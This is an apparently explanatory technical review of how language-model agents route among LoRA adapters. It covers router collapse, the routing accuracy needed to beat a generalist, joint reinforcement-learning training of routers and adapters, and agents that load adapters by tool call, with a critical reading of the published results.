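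Qiu and colleagues tracked the last layer of MixLoRA, an existing soft-routing method, as it trained on school mathematics. The effective support size, which measures how many adapters share the routing weight for an input, started at about 4 and fell to 1 within 1,000 steps. These values come from the most concentrated weights at each step, so a typical input may have used more adapters. They call this decline routing weight collapse. It differs from router collapse, in which almost every input goes to the same expert, because the dominant adapter can change from one input to the next.

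MixLoRA trains its adapters and router together, so adapters trained beforehand may behave differently. As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues give every active adapter the same fixed weight and train the router by reinforcement learning.

### What each router needs

The routers differ in what a developer must supply beforehand and in how much work they add to each request.

| Router | When it chooses | What it needs beforehand | Work at run time |
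|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Once per request | Prompts labelled by domain | One pass through a small model |
| LoRAUTER | Once per request | Labelled examples of each task and a search over the adapters | One embedding, one comparison per task, three adapters |
| LoRAWeaver | Once per request, at each layer | Adapter weights and 20 unlabelled texts per adapter | One extra pass, with every adapter scored at each layer |
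| Adaptive Minds | Once per request | A description of each adapter | One extra call to the base model |
| Arrow | Every token, at each layer | Adapter weights | Every adapter scored at each layer |
| MoLoRA | Every token | Training text from every domain | A small gate and a few adapters |
| Hard-Routed MoR-LoRA (Molavi and colleagues) | Every token | Up to 1,000 prompts per domain, answered by the adapters | A linear router, one specialist and the attention adapter |

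### How accurate the router has to be

A developer can work out whether a router is good enough from three scores. Let g be the generalist's score, s the right specialist's and w the wrong specialist's. If the router chooses correctly with probability q, the specialists' expected score is qs + (1 − q)w. They beat the generalist when q is greater than

q* = (g − w) / (s − w)

If the generalist scores g = 0.70, the right specialist s = 0.80 and a wrong specialist w = 0.40, the router must choose correctly 75% of the time (0.30/0.40) to match the generalist. This break-even accuracy rises to 94% if the right specialist scores only 0.72. It falls to 33% if the right specialist scores 0.80 but a wrong one scores 0.65.

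In Li and colleagues' results on mathematics, code and puzzles, the puzzle specialist scored 62.0 on puzzles, the generalist trained on all three domains 49.7, and the mathematics and code specialists about 22.5. A router therefore has to be right about 69% of the time on puzzles to match the generalist. On code, the specialist led the generalist by only 0.4 points. If misrouted requests went to the mathematics specialist, the router would have to be right 96% of the time. On mathematics the generalist beat the specialist, so even a perfect router would score lower than the generalist.

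The value of w depends on which mistakes the router makes. Confusing two similar adapters may do little harm, but a request sent to an adapter with a different output format can fail completely. A router can also raise w by sending uncertain requests to the base model or to a generalist. Molavi and colleagues suggest adding a route to the base model but haven't tested it.

Errors accumulate when the router chooses several times during one task. If each choice is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten choices in a task are correct only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If any wrong choice lowers the task's score from 0.80 to 0.40, the expected score is 0.64, below the generalist's 0.70. With a single choice, it would be 0.78. To match the generalist over ten choices, the router would need to be correct 97.2% of the time on each.

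This calculation is pessimistic for many systems. A router that misclassifies a request may make the same mistake at every step, so errors tend to cluster in fewer tasks. A single badly chosen token may also be harmless, and an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and recover.

Back and colleagues measured how much misrouting harms the performance of adapters that store facts. They first trained adapters on 64,000 tokens of made-up names and phone numbers. In a test that assumed perfect routing, eight rank-4 adapters, each holding one-eighth of the list, recalled the numbers much better than one rank-32 adapter with the same number of parameters.

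In one experiment, 15 research papers were stored in separate adapters, and a router chose among them by comparing each question's embedding with the papers' text. The routed adapters scored well below what perfect routing would have achieved, and also below one adapter trained on all the papers. A wrong choice is harmful here because the chosen adapter contains none of the facts the question asks about.

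On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about long stories, adapters trained on separate chunks of text scored 6.7 to 8.9 points below a single adapter across four base models. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, the gap was 0.4 to 5.5 points. Besides misrouting, one cause is that some questions need evidence from several chunks. Combining the three most likely adapters matched or beat the single adapter on QuALITY with three of the four base models, but still scored lower on NarrativeQA.

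### Tasks that no adapter was trained for

Public collections contain thousands of adapters, and researchers have proposed ways to reuse them for tasks that none of them was trained on. *Pause Recycling LoRAs* (2025) argues that researchers should stop inventing new methods until they understand when this reuse works. One of its main tests uses two-hop questions, which require using two facts in sequence.

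Suppose one adapter has learned that Ana's manager is Ben, and another that Ben works in Oslo. To say where Ana's manager works, a model has to retrieve the first fact and use it to look up the second. A router that picks one adapter supplies only one of the two facts. Averaging the adapters supplies both facts at reduced strength, but neither adapter was trained to use the result of one lookup in another. The paper tests averaging and dynamic selection and finds that they often fail to combine knowledge from separate training sets, especially knowledge that was rare in pretraining.

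Writing out the intermediate answer could help. Once the model has written "Ben", a router that chooses again can switch to the second adapter, and an agent that calls adapters one after another can do the same. The model then doesn't have to do both lookups at once, but the router still has to switch at the right moment.

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs* (2026) examines methods that use a small data set from a new task to tune how they combine adapters from a collection of nearly 1,000 public ones, all made for the same 8-billion-parameter model. These methods improved on the base model but offered little advantage over training a new adapter on the same data. Adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well as real ones, so the gain may come from regularisation rather than from skills stored in the adapters. However, reuse did produce transfer when the collection contained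 a closely related adapter.

Dhasade and colleagues tested LoRAUTER after removing the adapter for the task being tested. With the smaller base model, its blend of other adapters reached 88.4% of the removed adapter's score, compared with 81.8% for the single best remaining adapter. With 1,567 adapters from a public website in place of their own 48, LoRAUTER reached 85.7%.

These percentages are relative to a specialist, so they don't show how much the base model gained. In another version of the test, LoRAUTER could use up to 200 labelled examples from the new task to choose adapters, and its score rose to 92.7%. The comparison that matters for the recycling dispute is with a new adapter trained on the same examples, but Dhasade and colleagues compared LoRAUTER only with other ways of combining adapters and with the task's own adapter.

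D Souza and colleagues took adapters trained on 48 language tasks and tested them on other benchmarks. The routing method LoRAWeaver raised the smaller base model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 30.2% to 47.9%. But six other routing methods scored between 42.3% and 49.3%, so the choice of adapters mattered much less than having an adapter at all. On school mathematics, the base model scored 0% and LoRAWeaver 3.9%. A score of exactly zero suggests that the base model wasn't giving its answers in the expected format, which adapters trained to answer short questions could fix without adding knowledge.

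Molavi and colleagues' results on new data sets have the same weakness. On SVAMP, a set of 300 arithmetic word problems, their router raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 1.7% to 81.3%, but an 8-billion-parameter model's only from 82.0% to 85.7%. The smaller model probably learned mostly how to present its answers. SVAMP also resembles the mathematics adapter's training data, so it tests a new data set more than a new kind of task.

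On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the two models gained 13.7 and 8.0 points even though none of the five adapters had been trained on sentiment. These gains are harder to dismiss, but the test doesn't show whether they came from transferred skill or better formatting. A team with a few hundred examples of a new task could find out by training a new adapter on them and comparing it with the routed collection on the same held-out questions.

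## Training the router and the adapters together

When a router chooses among finished adapters, the developers have already decided how to divide the work. If the router and the adapters train together, the agent's rewards can determine that division instead. Joint training is difficult because an adapter learns only from the inputs the router sends it, while the router learns only from how well the adapters already perform, which depends on the inputs it has sent them.

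### How joint training goes wrong

Suppose two adapters each solve 20% of their tasks at the start, and each gains one percentage point per 100 steps it is trained on. A few lucky attempts lead the router to send 60% of the inputs to adapter 1. After 1,000 steps in total, adapter 1 solves 26% of its tasks and adapter 2 solves 24%, so adapter 1 is now better. If the router raises adapter 1's share to 70%, the scores after another 1,000 steps are 33% and 27%. Although the adapters started out equal, the gap keeps growing until almost every input goes to adapter 1, an outcome called router collapse.

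The adapters can also become copies of one another if they receive similar inputs. The reward then no longer depends on which one the router picks, so the router gets no training signal that favours sending them different work.

Even without collapse, a single reward has to train both the router and the adapters. An attempt can fail because the router picked the wrong adapter or because the right adapter produced a poor action. If the same advantage updates both, an adapter's mistake makes a good routing choice less likely, and a bad routing choice makes the chosen adapter less likely to repeat an action that was the best it could produce.

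### One training step with four adapters

Yang and colleagues used PA-MoE (phase-aware mixture of experts) to train four rank-32 adapters on ALFWorld's household tasks. They wanted to keep easy tasks from dominating training. With one shared policy, simple pick-and-place tasks supplied more than half of the loss in 75% of training batches, while heating, cooling and cleaning tasks did so in only 5%.

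Suppose the agent has to put a clean mug in the coffee machine and is standing at the sink with a dirty one. A training step runs as follows:

1. The frozen base model encodes the goal and the current observation as lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, reads the last five actions and observations.
2. Another small network turns this information into four probabilities. The router picks the adapter with the highest one, say adapter 2 at 0.7.
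3. The base model, with adapter 2 at full strength, writes the action that cleans the mug.
4. When the attempts at the task are over, the reinforcement learning method computes an advantage for this step. The main experiments use GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same situation in different attempts.
5. The advantage updates adapter 2. The other three adapters get no gradient from this step.
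6. The same advantage updates the router by the REINFORCE rule, which makes a choice more likely in proportion to its advantage. If cleaning the mug helped, the router becomes more likely to pick adapter 2 in similar situations.

The training loss is the reinforcement learning loss plus three penalties. The switching penalty is 0.05 times the share of consecutive steps where the adapter changes. A count of changes has no gradient, so the router's update uses a smooth substitute, 1 − Σ pₖqₖ, where p and q are the router's probabilities at two consecutive steps. The substitute is 0.48 if p and q are both (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and 0.84 if the 0.7 moves to another adapter at the second step.

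The balance penalty is Σ(fₖ − 1/4)², where fₖ is the share of decisions that go to adapter k. It is zero when the shares are equal and 0.75 when one adapter gets every decision. The diversity penalty is the sum of max(0, 0.1 − KL) over all pairs of adapters, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. It penalises only pairs with a divergence below 0.1, meaning that they give nearly the same probabilities to actions.

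Without the balance penalty, the router sent nearly all decisions to one adapter and the success rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Without the diversity penalty, the adapters converged on the same behaviour and the rate fell to 88.3%, equal to that of one shared adapter. The balance penalty has a weight of only 0.001, so it never adds more than 0.00075 to the loss. A penalty that small can prevent the collapse onto one adapter only if the collapse grows from a slight imbalance, as in the example of the two equal adapters.

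PA-MoE does little to make the router explore. Yang and colleagues divide the router's scores by a temperature that falls from 2.0 to 0.5, intending the router to try more adapters early on. But PA-MoE always picks the adapter with the highest score, and dividing all four scores by the same number does not change which one is highest. The temperature therefore changes the size of the router's updates but not its immediate choices. REINFORCE normally relies on random choices to reveal whether another option would have been better.

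### How much of the gain comes from routing

Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 household tasks of six types and tested it on 140 validation tasks. In their main result, PA-MoE scored 7.7 points higher than GiGPO training of the model's own weights. Its lead was smaller over methods closer to it in design.

| Compared with | Success rate | PA-MoE's lead |
|---|---|---|
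| GiGPO on all weights, without standardised advantages | 86.1 | 7.7 |
| GiGPO on all weights, standard version | 86.7 | 7.1 |
| One rank-32 adapter | 88.3 | 5.5 |
| GEPO, another reinforcement learning method | 89.1 | 4.7 |
| Four adapters, switched at random about as often as in PA-MoE | 90.6 | 3.2 |
| One rank-128 adapter | 91.4 | 2.4 |
| Four adapters, switched every five steps | 92.2 | 1.6 |

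Yang and colleagues attribute 1.5 points of the lead over one small adapter to the extra parameters and 4.0 to routing, but the split calculated from their own scores is 3.1 and 2.4. The learned router also improves little on a fixed schedule. Switching adapters every five steps may work well because it ties each adapter to a part of the episode, and an agent usually searches for an object before handling it.

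The results are also noisy. The overall success rates for one, two, four and six adapters correspond exactly to 113, 117, 120 and 110 successes out of 128, and the rates for each task type fit the same total. This looks like a single round of 128 attempts per setting, although the paper describes averages over three seeds. If so, the 5.5-point lead over one small adapter amounts to seven tasks, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. The rise from 62.5% to 75% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp is one more success in eight attempts. The comparisons of penalties and adapter counts also use the validation tasks, which favours the configuration that came out best.

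On WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description, PA-MoE succeeded on 82.3% of 500 tasks. GiGPO without adapters reached 67.4% and GEPO 75.6%. The gains were largest on tasks that require comparing prices across pages. Both the improvement and the test are larger here, but the comparisons with single adapters cover only the household tasks, so the effect of extra parameters on WebShop is unknown.

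The gains also depend on the reinforcement learning method. With GRPO, PA-MoE raised household success from 72.8% to 74.2%, and with PPO, an older method, from 54.4% to 56.2%. The baselines varied by more than three points between seeds, so both gains could be chance. Success on some task types fell, from 59.7% to 50.0% on cooling tasks with GRPO, and from 97.7% to 87.5% on simple picking tasks when a 7-billion-parameter model used GiGPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that methods such as GRPO estimate advantages less well when four adapters divide the attempts. They attribute the larger model's drop to routing errors, which matter more when the baseline rarely fails.

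### How often to switch and how many adapters to train

PA-MoE chooses an adapter at every environment step, and the switching penalty groups those steps into phases. Yang and colleagues compared this with a router that chooses for each token and another that mostly keeps the adapter it chose at the start of the task.

| Routing | Steps per episode at which the adapter changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
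| Per token, no penalties | 45 | 85.7 |
| Per token, all penalties | 15 | 88.2 |
| Per step, no switching penalty | 36 | 85.2 |
| Per step, switching penalty 0.01 | 20 | 90.6 |
| Per step, switching penalty 0.05 (PA-MoE) | 8 | 93.8 |
| Per step, switching penalty 0.10 | 5 | 91.4 |
| Per step, switching penalty 0.20 | 3 | 87.5 |
| Per trajectory | 3 | 88.5 |

Choosing an adapter per step was no better than choosing per token until the penalty reduced switching. Each adapter probably needs to handle several steps in a row to learn a coherent skill, but a strong penalty stops the router from changing adapters when the work changes. At the best setting, phases lasted 4.8 steps on average, and 85% of episodes returned to an adapter used earlier. The router's phases agreed with human labels on 87% of steps in 50 episodes.

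Some errors remain. Among 100 failed episodes, 23 involved rapid switching between adapters within one phase, 18 involved choosing the wrong adapter, and 15 involved an adapter with too little training. In one failed episode, the router changed adapters while the agent was still cleaning a mug, and the agent walked away from the sink.

The success rate was 91.4% with two adapters, 91.7% with three, 93.8% with four, 91.2% with five and 85.9% with six. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop at six mainly to each adapter having less data. An even split gives each of four adapters 25% of the steps, but each of six only 17%. The split at six was also uneven, with two adapters handling 47% of the decisions and one only 8%. Less data is probably not the whole cause, because the average share falls only from 20% to 17% between five adapters and six, while success drops by 5.3 points. The router also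 became less stable with six adapters, switching at least three times within five steps in 18% of episodes.

A developer can use these measurements to choose the number of adapters without a full search. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with four and training for 10 to 20 epochs. The developer adds more if the router's top probability is below 0.6 in more than 20% of decisions, as happened with two adapters. There are too many if any adapter handles less than 10% of decisions or if rapid switching affects more than 15% of episodes.

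### Separate credit for the router and the adapters

PA-MoE updates the router and the chosen adapter with the same advantage, while *MoRSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different advantage for each. MoRSE writes software by splitting a task into subtasks. For each subtask, a merger combines the earlier results that the subtask needs, and an executor writes the code. The merger and executor share a frozen base model and six rank-8 adapters, one for each role and four for kinds of subtask. Each executor call adds the executor adapter and two subtask adapters to the base model, each with a weight of one third.

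The router encodes the subtask's description as a list of 128 numbers and compares it with each subtask adapter's prototype, a learned list of the same length. During training, it picks two adapters at random, favouring those whose prototypes are more similar to the encoded description. After training, it picks the two with the most similar prototypes.

For each subtask in training, the router samples four routes, meaning four choices of adapters, and the model writes four answers on each. A program scores every answer, for instance by running unit tests. Standard GRPO would compare each answer with the average of all 16. MoRSE makes two comparisons:

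adapters' advantage = (u − μ_b) / σ_b

router's advantage = (μ_b − μ) / σ_μ

The answer's score is u, μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on its route, and μ and σ_μ are the mean and standard deviation of the route means.

Take two routes with two answers each. Route A's answers score 0.9 and 0.7, and route B's score 0.5 and 0.1.

| Answer | Score | Advantage in standard GRPO | Adapters' advantage in MoRSE |
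|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, first | 0.9 | +1.18 | +1 |
| Route A, second | 0.7 | +0.51 | −1 |
| Route B, first | 0.5 | −0.17 | +1 |
| Route B, second | 0.1 | −1.52 | −1 |

Standard GRPO makes route A's second answer more likely, even though it was worse than the first, and makes route B's first answer less likely, although it was the better of that route's two. MoRSE instead trains each route's adapters to make the better of their own answers more likely. It trains the router on the routes' mean rewards, 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, which give advantages of +1 and −1. Adapters on a weak route can therefore keep improving, as long as the router still samples them.

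The scores in this example have a variance of 0.0875, of which 0.0625 comes from differences between routes. Li and colleagues prove that, before scaling, comparing answers within a route removes the noise from these differences and leaves the adapters' expected update unchanged. They make no such claim for the router or for the stability of joint training as a whole.

The experiments suggest that splitting credit matters a lot. The table gives the percentage of generated programs that ran, on tasks held back from training.

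| Arrangement | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask system without training | 72.5 | 78.8 |
| One fixed adapter, standard GRPO | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Routed adapters, standard GRPO | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| Routed adapters, separate credit (MoRSE) | 86.3 | 87.3 |

With standard GRPO, routed adapters scored lower than a single fixed adapter with as many parameters as each routed call uses. Separate credit raised their scores by 12.5 and 14.8 points. MoRSE's lead over the fixed adapter is smaller. Nearly all scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 80 programs, so 86.3% against 82.5% is a difference of three programs. Li and colleagues ran most settings with one seed. A fixed adapter with as many parameters as all six routed adapters combined scored 81.3% on the smaller model, so adding parameters did not close the gap.

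The reward and the quality scores share some components, so Li and colleagues also ran the programs and checked them against requirements not used in training. MoRSE's programs met 61.9% of the requirements by a pattern-matching test, compared with 58.2% for the fixed adapter. Under stricter grading by another language model, the figures were 22.4% and 20.2%, respectively.

They also withheld 8 of the 40 categories of software from training. On those categories, MoRSE's programs ran 96.3% of the time with the smaller model and 80.0% with the larger one, compared with 88.8% and 76.3% for the fixed adapter. For scientific programming, they trained on physics, mathematics and materials science and tested on chemistry and biology. With the smaller model, MoRSE solved 24.7% of the steps and the fixed adapter 22.2%, a difference of about two steps, and neither solved a complete problem. Routing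 did better in all four comparisons, but by small margins and only on code.

The trained router relies heavily on a few adapters. It picked the same pair for 76% of the test subtasks, and it picked one adapter for every subtask and another for only 2.6%. Li and colleagues interpret this as one general adapter with specialists beside it. As evidence against collapse, they report that the router's probabilities are close to even. But the router computes these probabilities directly from cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so with four adapters no probability can exceed 71%. Fairly even probabilities therefore result partly from the design. Training also includes a term that rewards even probabilities and another that keeps the prototypes apart.

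Li and colleagues expected one shared adapter to fall short because the base model's activations for different groups of subtasks lie largely in different directions. They compared the eight main directions for each group and found an average divergence of about 0.75, where 0 means identical directions and 1 means unrelated ones. They prove that, at this divergence, a single rank-8 adapter can cover at most 75% of what two groups need on average. The argument doesn't apply to the fixed adapter in their experiments, which has rank 24 and could hold eight directions for each of three groups. Activations are also only an indirect guide to the weight changes a task requires.

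### Other remedies for collapse

Qiu and colleagues' ReMix gives the active adapters equal weights to prevent routing weight collapse. To train the router, it samples several sets of adapters for each input and makes those with a below-average loss more likely. On school mathematics, four active rank-8 adapters scored 64.2%, compared with 59.2% for one rank-32 adapter. The four active adapters together have as many parameters as the single one, but ReMix stores eight adapters. Across three tests of mathematics, code and science questions, ReMix averaged 60.8%, MixLoRA 57.4% and the best single adapter 58.0%. These were supervised tasks with short answers, so the method remains untested on agents.

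Large models with built-in experts face a related problem in reinforcement learning. If the router has changed since the model wrote a token, the token may pass through different experts, and GRPO's ratio of new to old probability then mixes the router's change with the experts' learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training such models, recommends comparing whole sequences instead of single tokens. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) introduces a method that gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted a lot, which made GRPO more stable. Gradients must not flow through this weight, because training a small model collapsed after about 40 steps when they did. PA-MoE avoids the mismatch in its adapters' updates by computing both probabilities with the same adapter.

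### Adapters assigned by role

When each agent's role determines its adapter, as in *GURU*, the system needs no learned router. Each adapter receives its own role's data, so router collapse cannot occur. The developer still has to decide whether the roles differ enough to justify separate weights.

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares sharing one model between two agents with giving each agent its own complete model. On coding tasks, one agent writes the program and the other writes tests for it. On mathematics, one reasons in words and the other writes code to compute the answer. The paper's training method, AT-GRPO, samples four candidate outputs at each agent's turn and compares them only with each other. Standard GRPO samples whole attempts, whose histories differ after the first turn, so their later turns are not comparable. The table gives scores for models with 1.7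 and 8 billion parameters after AT-GRPO training.

| Benchmark | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, one per role | 8B, shared | 8B, one per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
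| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Path planning on a grid | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |

On code, separate models beat a shared model by an average of 2.4 points at the smaller model size and 1.2 at the larger. In mathematics, the smaller shared model was 4.4 points ahead on OlympiadBench. Zhao and colleagues explain that writing and testing code are distinct skills, while an agent that computes an answer also has to reason, so it benefits from the other agent's data. The AIME results are less reliable because each test has only 30 questions.

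The training method often mattered more than the choice between shared and separate weights. With the larger model, standard GRPO lowered the two-agent system's CodeContests score from 17.6% to 10.3%, whereas AT-GRPO reached 18.1% whether weights were shared or separate.

Separate models learned different jobs. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two trained models on the path-planning task, success fell from 96% to 6%. Separate weights weren't necessary for this task, though, since a shared model with a different prompt for each role also solved 96%. Joint training was essential, as agents that trained alone and then worked together solved only 16%.

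Giving each role its own adapter separates the roles with less memory and training time than giving each its own full model. PettingLLMs' *Three-Level Agent Specialization*, the documentation for the software behind AT-GRPO, compares the options for two agents and a 7-billion-parameter model. Training needs about 28 gigabytes of memory with shared weights, 30 with two adapters and 56 with two full models. It takes 1.2 times as long with adapters as with shared weights, and twice as long with full models.

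On the APPS coding test, PettingLLMs also gives rounded gains over a single agent of 12% for shared weights, 25% for adapters and 32% for full models. These don't match the published experiments, in which the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8% with shared weights and 46.5% with separate models. Park and colleagues provide better evidence on adapters. Their search agents scored about 1.4 points higher with a separate adapter for each role than with a shared one.

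Fixing the agents' roles removes the need to assign credit to a router, but credit must still be divided among the agents. A program may pass its tests because the coder wrote it well or because the tester found a bug in an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues add a reward for each agent's own work to the team's reward. The tester, for example, gets a higher reward when a program known to be correct passes the tester's tests. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead converts the shared reward into a separate signal for each role, based on how much that agent's contribution changed the outcome.

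## Agents that switch adapters during a task

In PA-MoE and MoRSE, a small network chooses the adapter. An agent can also choose its own adapter with a tool call, like the one it uses to search the web. The call changes the weights for the next part of the run but keeps the history, so after switching to a writing adapter, the agent can still use what it found with the search adapter. The record of the run includes every switch.

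### Loading an adapter with a tool call

Shi and colleagues built WeAct on this principle. The agent has two extra tools, one that loads an adapter by name and one that unloads it. On the bus-fare question, a run could go as follows:

1. The base model reads the question and calls the load tool with the name of the planning adapter.
2. The software activates the adapter and returns a message with instructions for the planning stage.
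3. The planning adapter lists the capitals and the figures to find, then calls the unload tool, which makes the base model active again.
4. The base model loads the search adapter, which finds and checks the fares and then unloads itself.
5. The base model loads the writing adapter, which writes the answer from the evidence in the history.

At most one adapter is active at a time, and a failed call leaves the weights unchanged. All the adapters stay in GPU memory, so the switch itself takes little time.

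These steps describe WeAct's free variant, in which the base model chooses each adapter and may return to an earlier one within limits set by the software. In the prescribed variant, the software loads the planning, search and writing adapters in that order. It switches to the next one when the active adapter calls the unload tool, uses up its budget or goes too long without calling any tool.

The load tool returns instructions along with its confirmation. For the search stage, these include the objective, useful results to aim for and a warning against restarting the plan or writing the final answer too early. Because the agent gets new instructions and new weights together, it is harder to tell which of the two improves its work.

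### Cutting trajectories into stages

Shi and colleagues started with 5,887 research trajectories from a public collection and 1,075 from their own agent runs. They cut these 6,962 trajectories into 6,962 planning samples, 7,437 search samples and 6,962 writing samples, and kept 200 of each type for validation.

In one search sample, the question is which Republicans elected to the US House of Representatives in 2008 had previously served in the Minnesota House. The sample contains the whole run through the end of the search stage, but the training loss counts only some of that text.

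| Part of the sample | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|
| Question, planning stage and the call that loads the search adapter | 0 |
| The search adapter's reasoning and its five calls to outside tools | 1 |
| The results of those calls | 0 |
| The call that unloads the search adapter | 1 |

The adapter thus learns when to hand over but not when to load itself. In the free variant, the base model decides when to load the adapter. It has not been trained to do this and relies on its general ability to call tools.

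WeAct keeps histories short by retaining the task and the five most recent tool outputs and replacing older outputs with placeholders. It does this in both training and use, so the adapters are trained on histories similar to those they later receive.

### Results on eight research benchmarks

Shi and colleagues compared the two variants with other ways of using the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows a static merge, which combines the three adapters into one fixed set of weights. It had the best average of the three merges they tried.

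| Benchmark | Prescribed order | Free choice | Full fine-tuning | One rank-128 adapter | Best static merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.8 | 46.6 | 41.8 | 35.9 | 35.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 56.3 | 53.2 | 50.9 | 49.7 | 47.6 |
| Bamboogle | 69.6 | 62.4 | 65.6 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| MuSiQue | 17.2 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| WebWalkerQA | 40.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 35.2 | 34.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 44.0 |
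| BrowseComp | 17.5 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| FRAMES | 68.3 | 62.6 | 66.4 | 55.8 | 48.1 |
| Average | 45.47 | 43.21 | 42.80 | 38.73 | 35.66 |

With standard errors of about 1.1 points on the averages, both variants clearly outperform the single adapter. The free variant performs about as well as full fine-tuning, and the prescribed variant's small lead over full fine-tuning is inconclusive.

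### How much of the gain comes from the workflow

Unlike the single models, the prescribed variant uses separate weights for each stage and makes the agent plan, search and write in a fixed order, with instructions for each stage. Shi and colleagues let each method keep its own way of managing context and calling the model. They report no run in which the fully fine-tuned model or the rank-128 adapter followed the same three stages with the same instructions.

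Several of the paper's own results suggest that the workflow matters. The prescribed and free variants use identical adapters, yet the prescribed variant scores 2.3 points higher, a larger gap than the free variant's lead over full fine-tuning.

Dividing the work among agents also helped the base model without any training. The base model averaged 33.1% in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and 39.5% with ManuSearch, a system that gives planning, searching and reading to separate agents. This 6.4-point gain is almost as large as the prescribed variant's 6.7-point lead over the single adapter. However, ManuSearch is a different workflow, so subtracting one figure from the other would not isolate the effect of the adapters.

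The fixed order probably also helps the agent finish. A workflow that ends with a writing stage makes an answer more likely, regardless of which weights are used. Shi and colleagues allowed up to two more attempts when a run ended without a valid answer. On GAIA, the single adapter used extra attempts on 26% of tasks, compared with 2% for the prescribed variant. Without them, the single adapter would have scored 28.2%.

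On 100 tasks, 57% of the prescribed variant's search queries contributed evidence to its answer, compared with 41% for the fully fine-tuned model and 32% for the single adapter. Either a better search adapter or a separate planning stage could explain the difference. Running the rank-128 adapter through the same stages would show how much the separate weights add.

### Adding a skill later

Because the adapters are separate, a developer can add another without retraining the rest. Shi and colleagues trained a code adapter on about 3,200 samples in which an agent uses code to calculate and check answers. They then registered the adapter's name and a short description with the load tool.

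| Benchmark | Tasks | Without the code adapter | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScience (science questions) | 200 | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| SciBench (university science problems) | 575 | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 100 | 14.0% | 16.0% |

The increases amount to about ten more correct answers out of 875, too few to show that the adapter helps. The evidence that it does no harm is a little stronger. The GAIA score rose by one point, and the agent used the code adapter on only 2 of 80 GAIA tasks that needed no computation. Shi and colleagues also used hashes of the stored weights to check that the base model and the other three adapters had not changed.

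The writing adapter was updated on scientific literature using 795 samples. When the agent used its adapters in the prescribed order, the update raised the score on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers, from 58.3 to 60.7, and the score on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long reports, from 26.5 to 27.7. The gains were smaller when the agent chose adapters freely. As with the code adapter, one update is a short test of continual learning. Shi and colleagues leave open how many adapters an agent can tell apart and how a long series of updates would affect its choices.

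### Two invented notations

A research agent's stages have a lot in common. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (Ge, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which each step needs a skill that the base model lacks and that conflicts with what it already knows. Ge invented two notations, Fauxjson and Fauxthon, by reassigning the symbols and keywords of the data format JSON and the programming language Python. In Fauxjson, for example, a closing brace might serve as an opening one.

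In each task, the agent translates a data file into JSON or Fauxjson, then writes a program in Python or Fauxthon that processes the result. Each of the four combinations of format and language has 50 tasks. The agent passes a task only if the translated file is correct and the program works on all ten test inputs, nine of which the agent has not seen.

Ge trained three rank-16 adapters on a 35-billion-parameter model: one on 20,000 Fauxjson translations, one on 20,000 Fauxthon exercises and one on both sets shuffled together. The self-switching agent had a tool for choosing between the base model and the two specialists, and one example of its use. A simpler system switched by rule, based on the type of file the agent was about to write.

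| Arrangement | JSON, Python | Fauxjson, Python | JSON, Fauxthon | Fauxjson, Fauxthon | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Fauxjson adapter throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fauxthon adapter throughout | 19 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 30 |
| One adapter trained on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-token routing with Arrow | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 43 |
| Specialist subagents | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
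| Switching by file type | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
| Self-switching | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |

Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, passed 75 without adapters. Switching therefore let the smaller model solve tasks it could not solve before. Ge ran every arrangement once, with one training seed, and a result near 25 out of 50 is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Self-switching beat subagents by far more than that. Its lead over the file-type rule is clear on Fauxjson with Python, but in the total it is not far larger than the uncertainty.

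On those tasks, the agent used the Fauxjson adapter to write the Python program as well. Ge describes this as a new strategy that the model discovered. The strategy makes some sense because the program has to read a Fauxjson file and that adapter can handle the notation. But the agent may just have failed to switch, since the Fauxjson adapter's training never included a call to the switching tool. Staying on that adapter would do little harm when the next step needs Python, but it would make the task fail when the next step needs Fauxthon, which the adapter cannot write.

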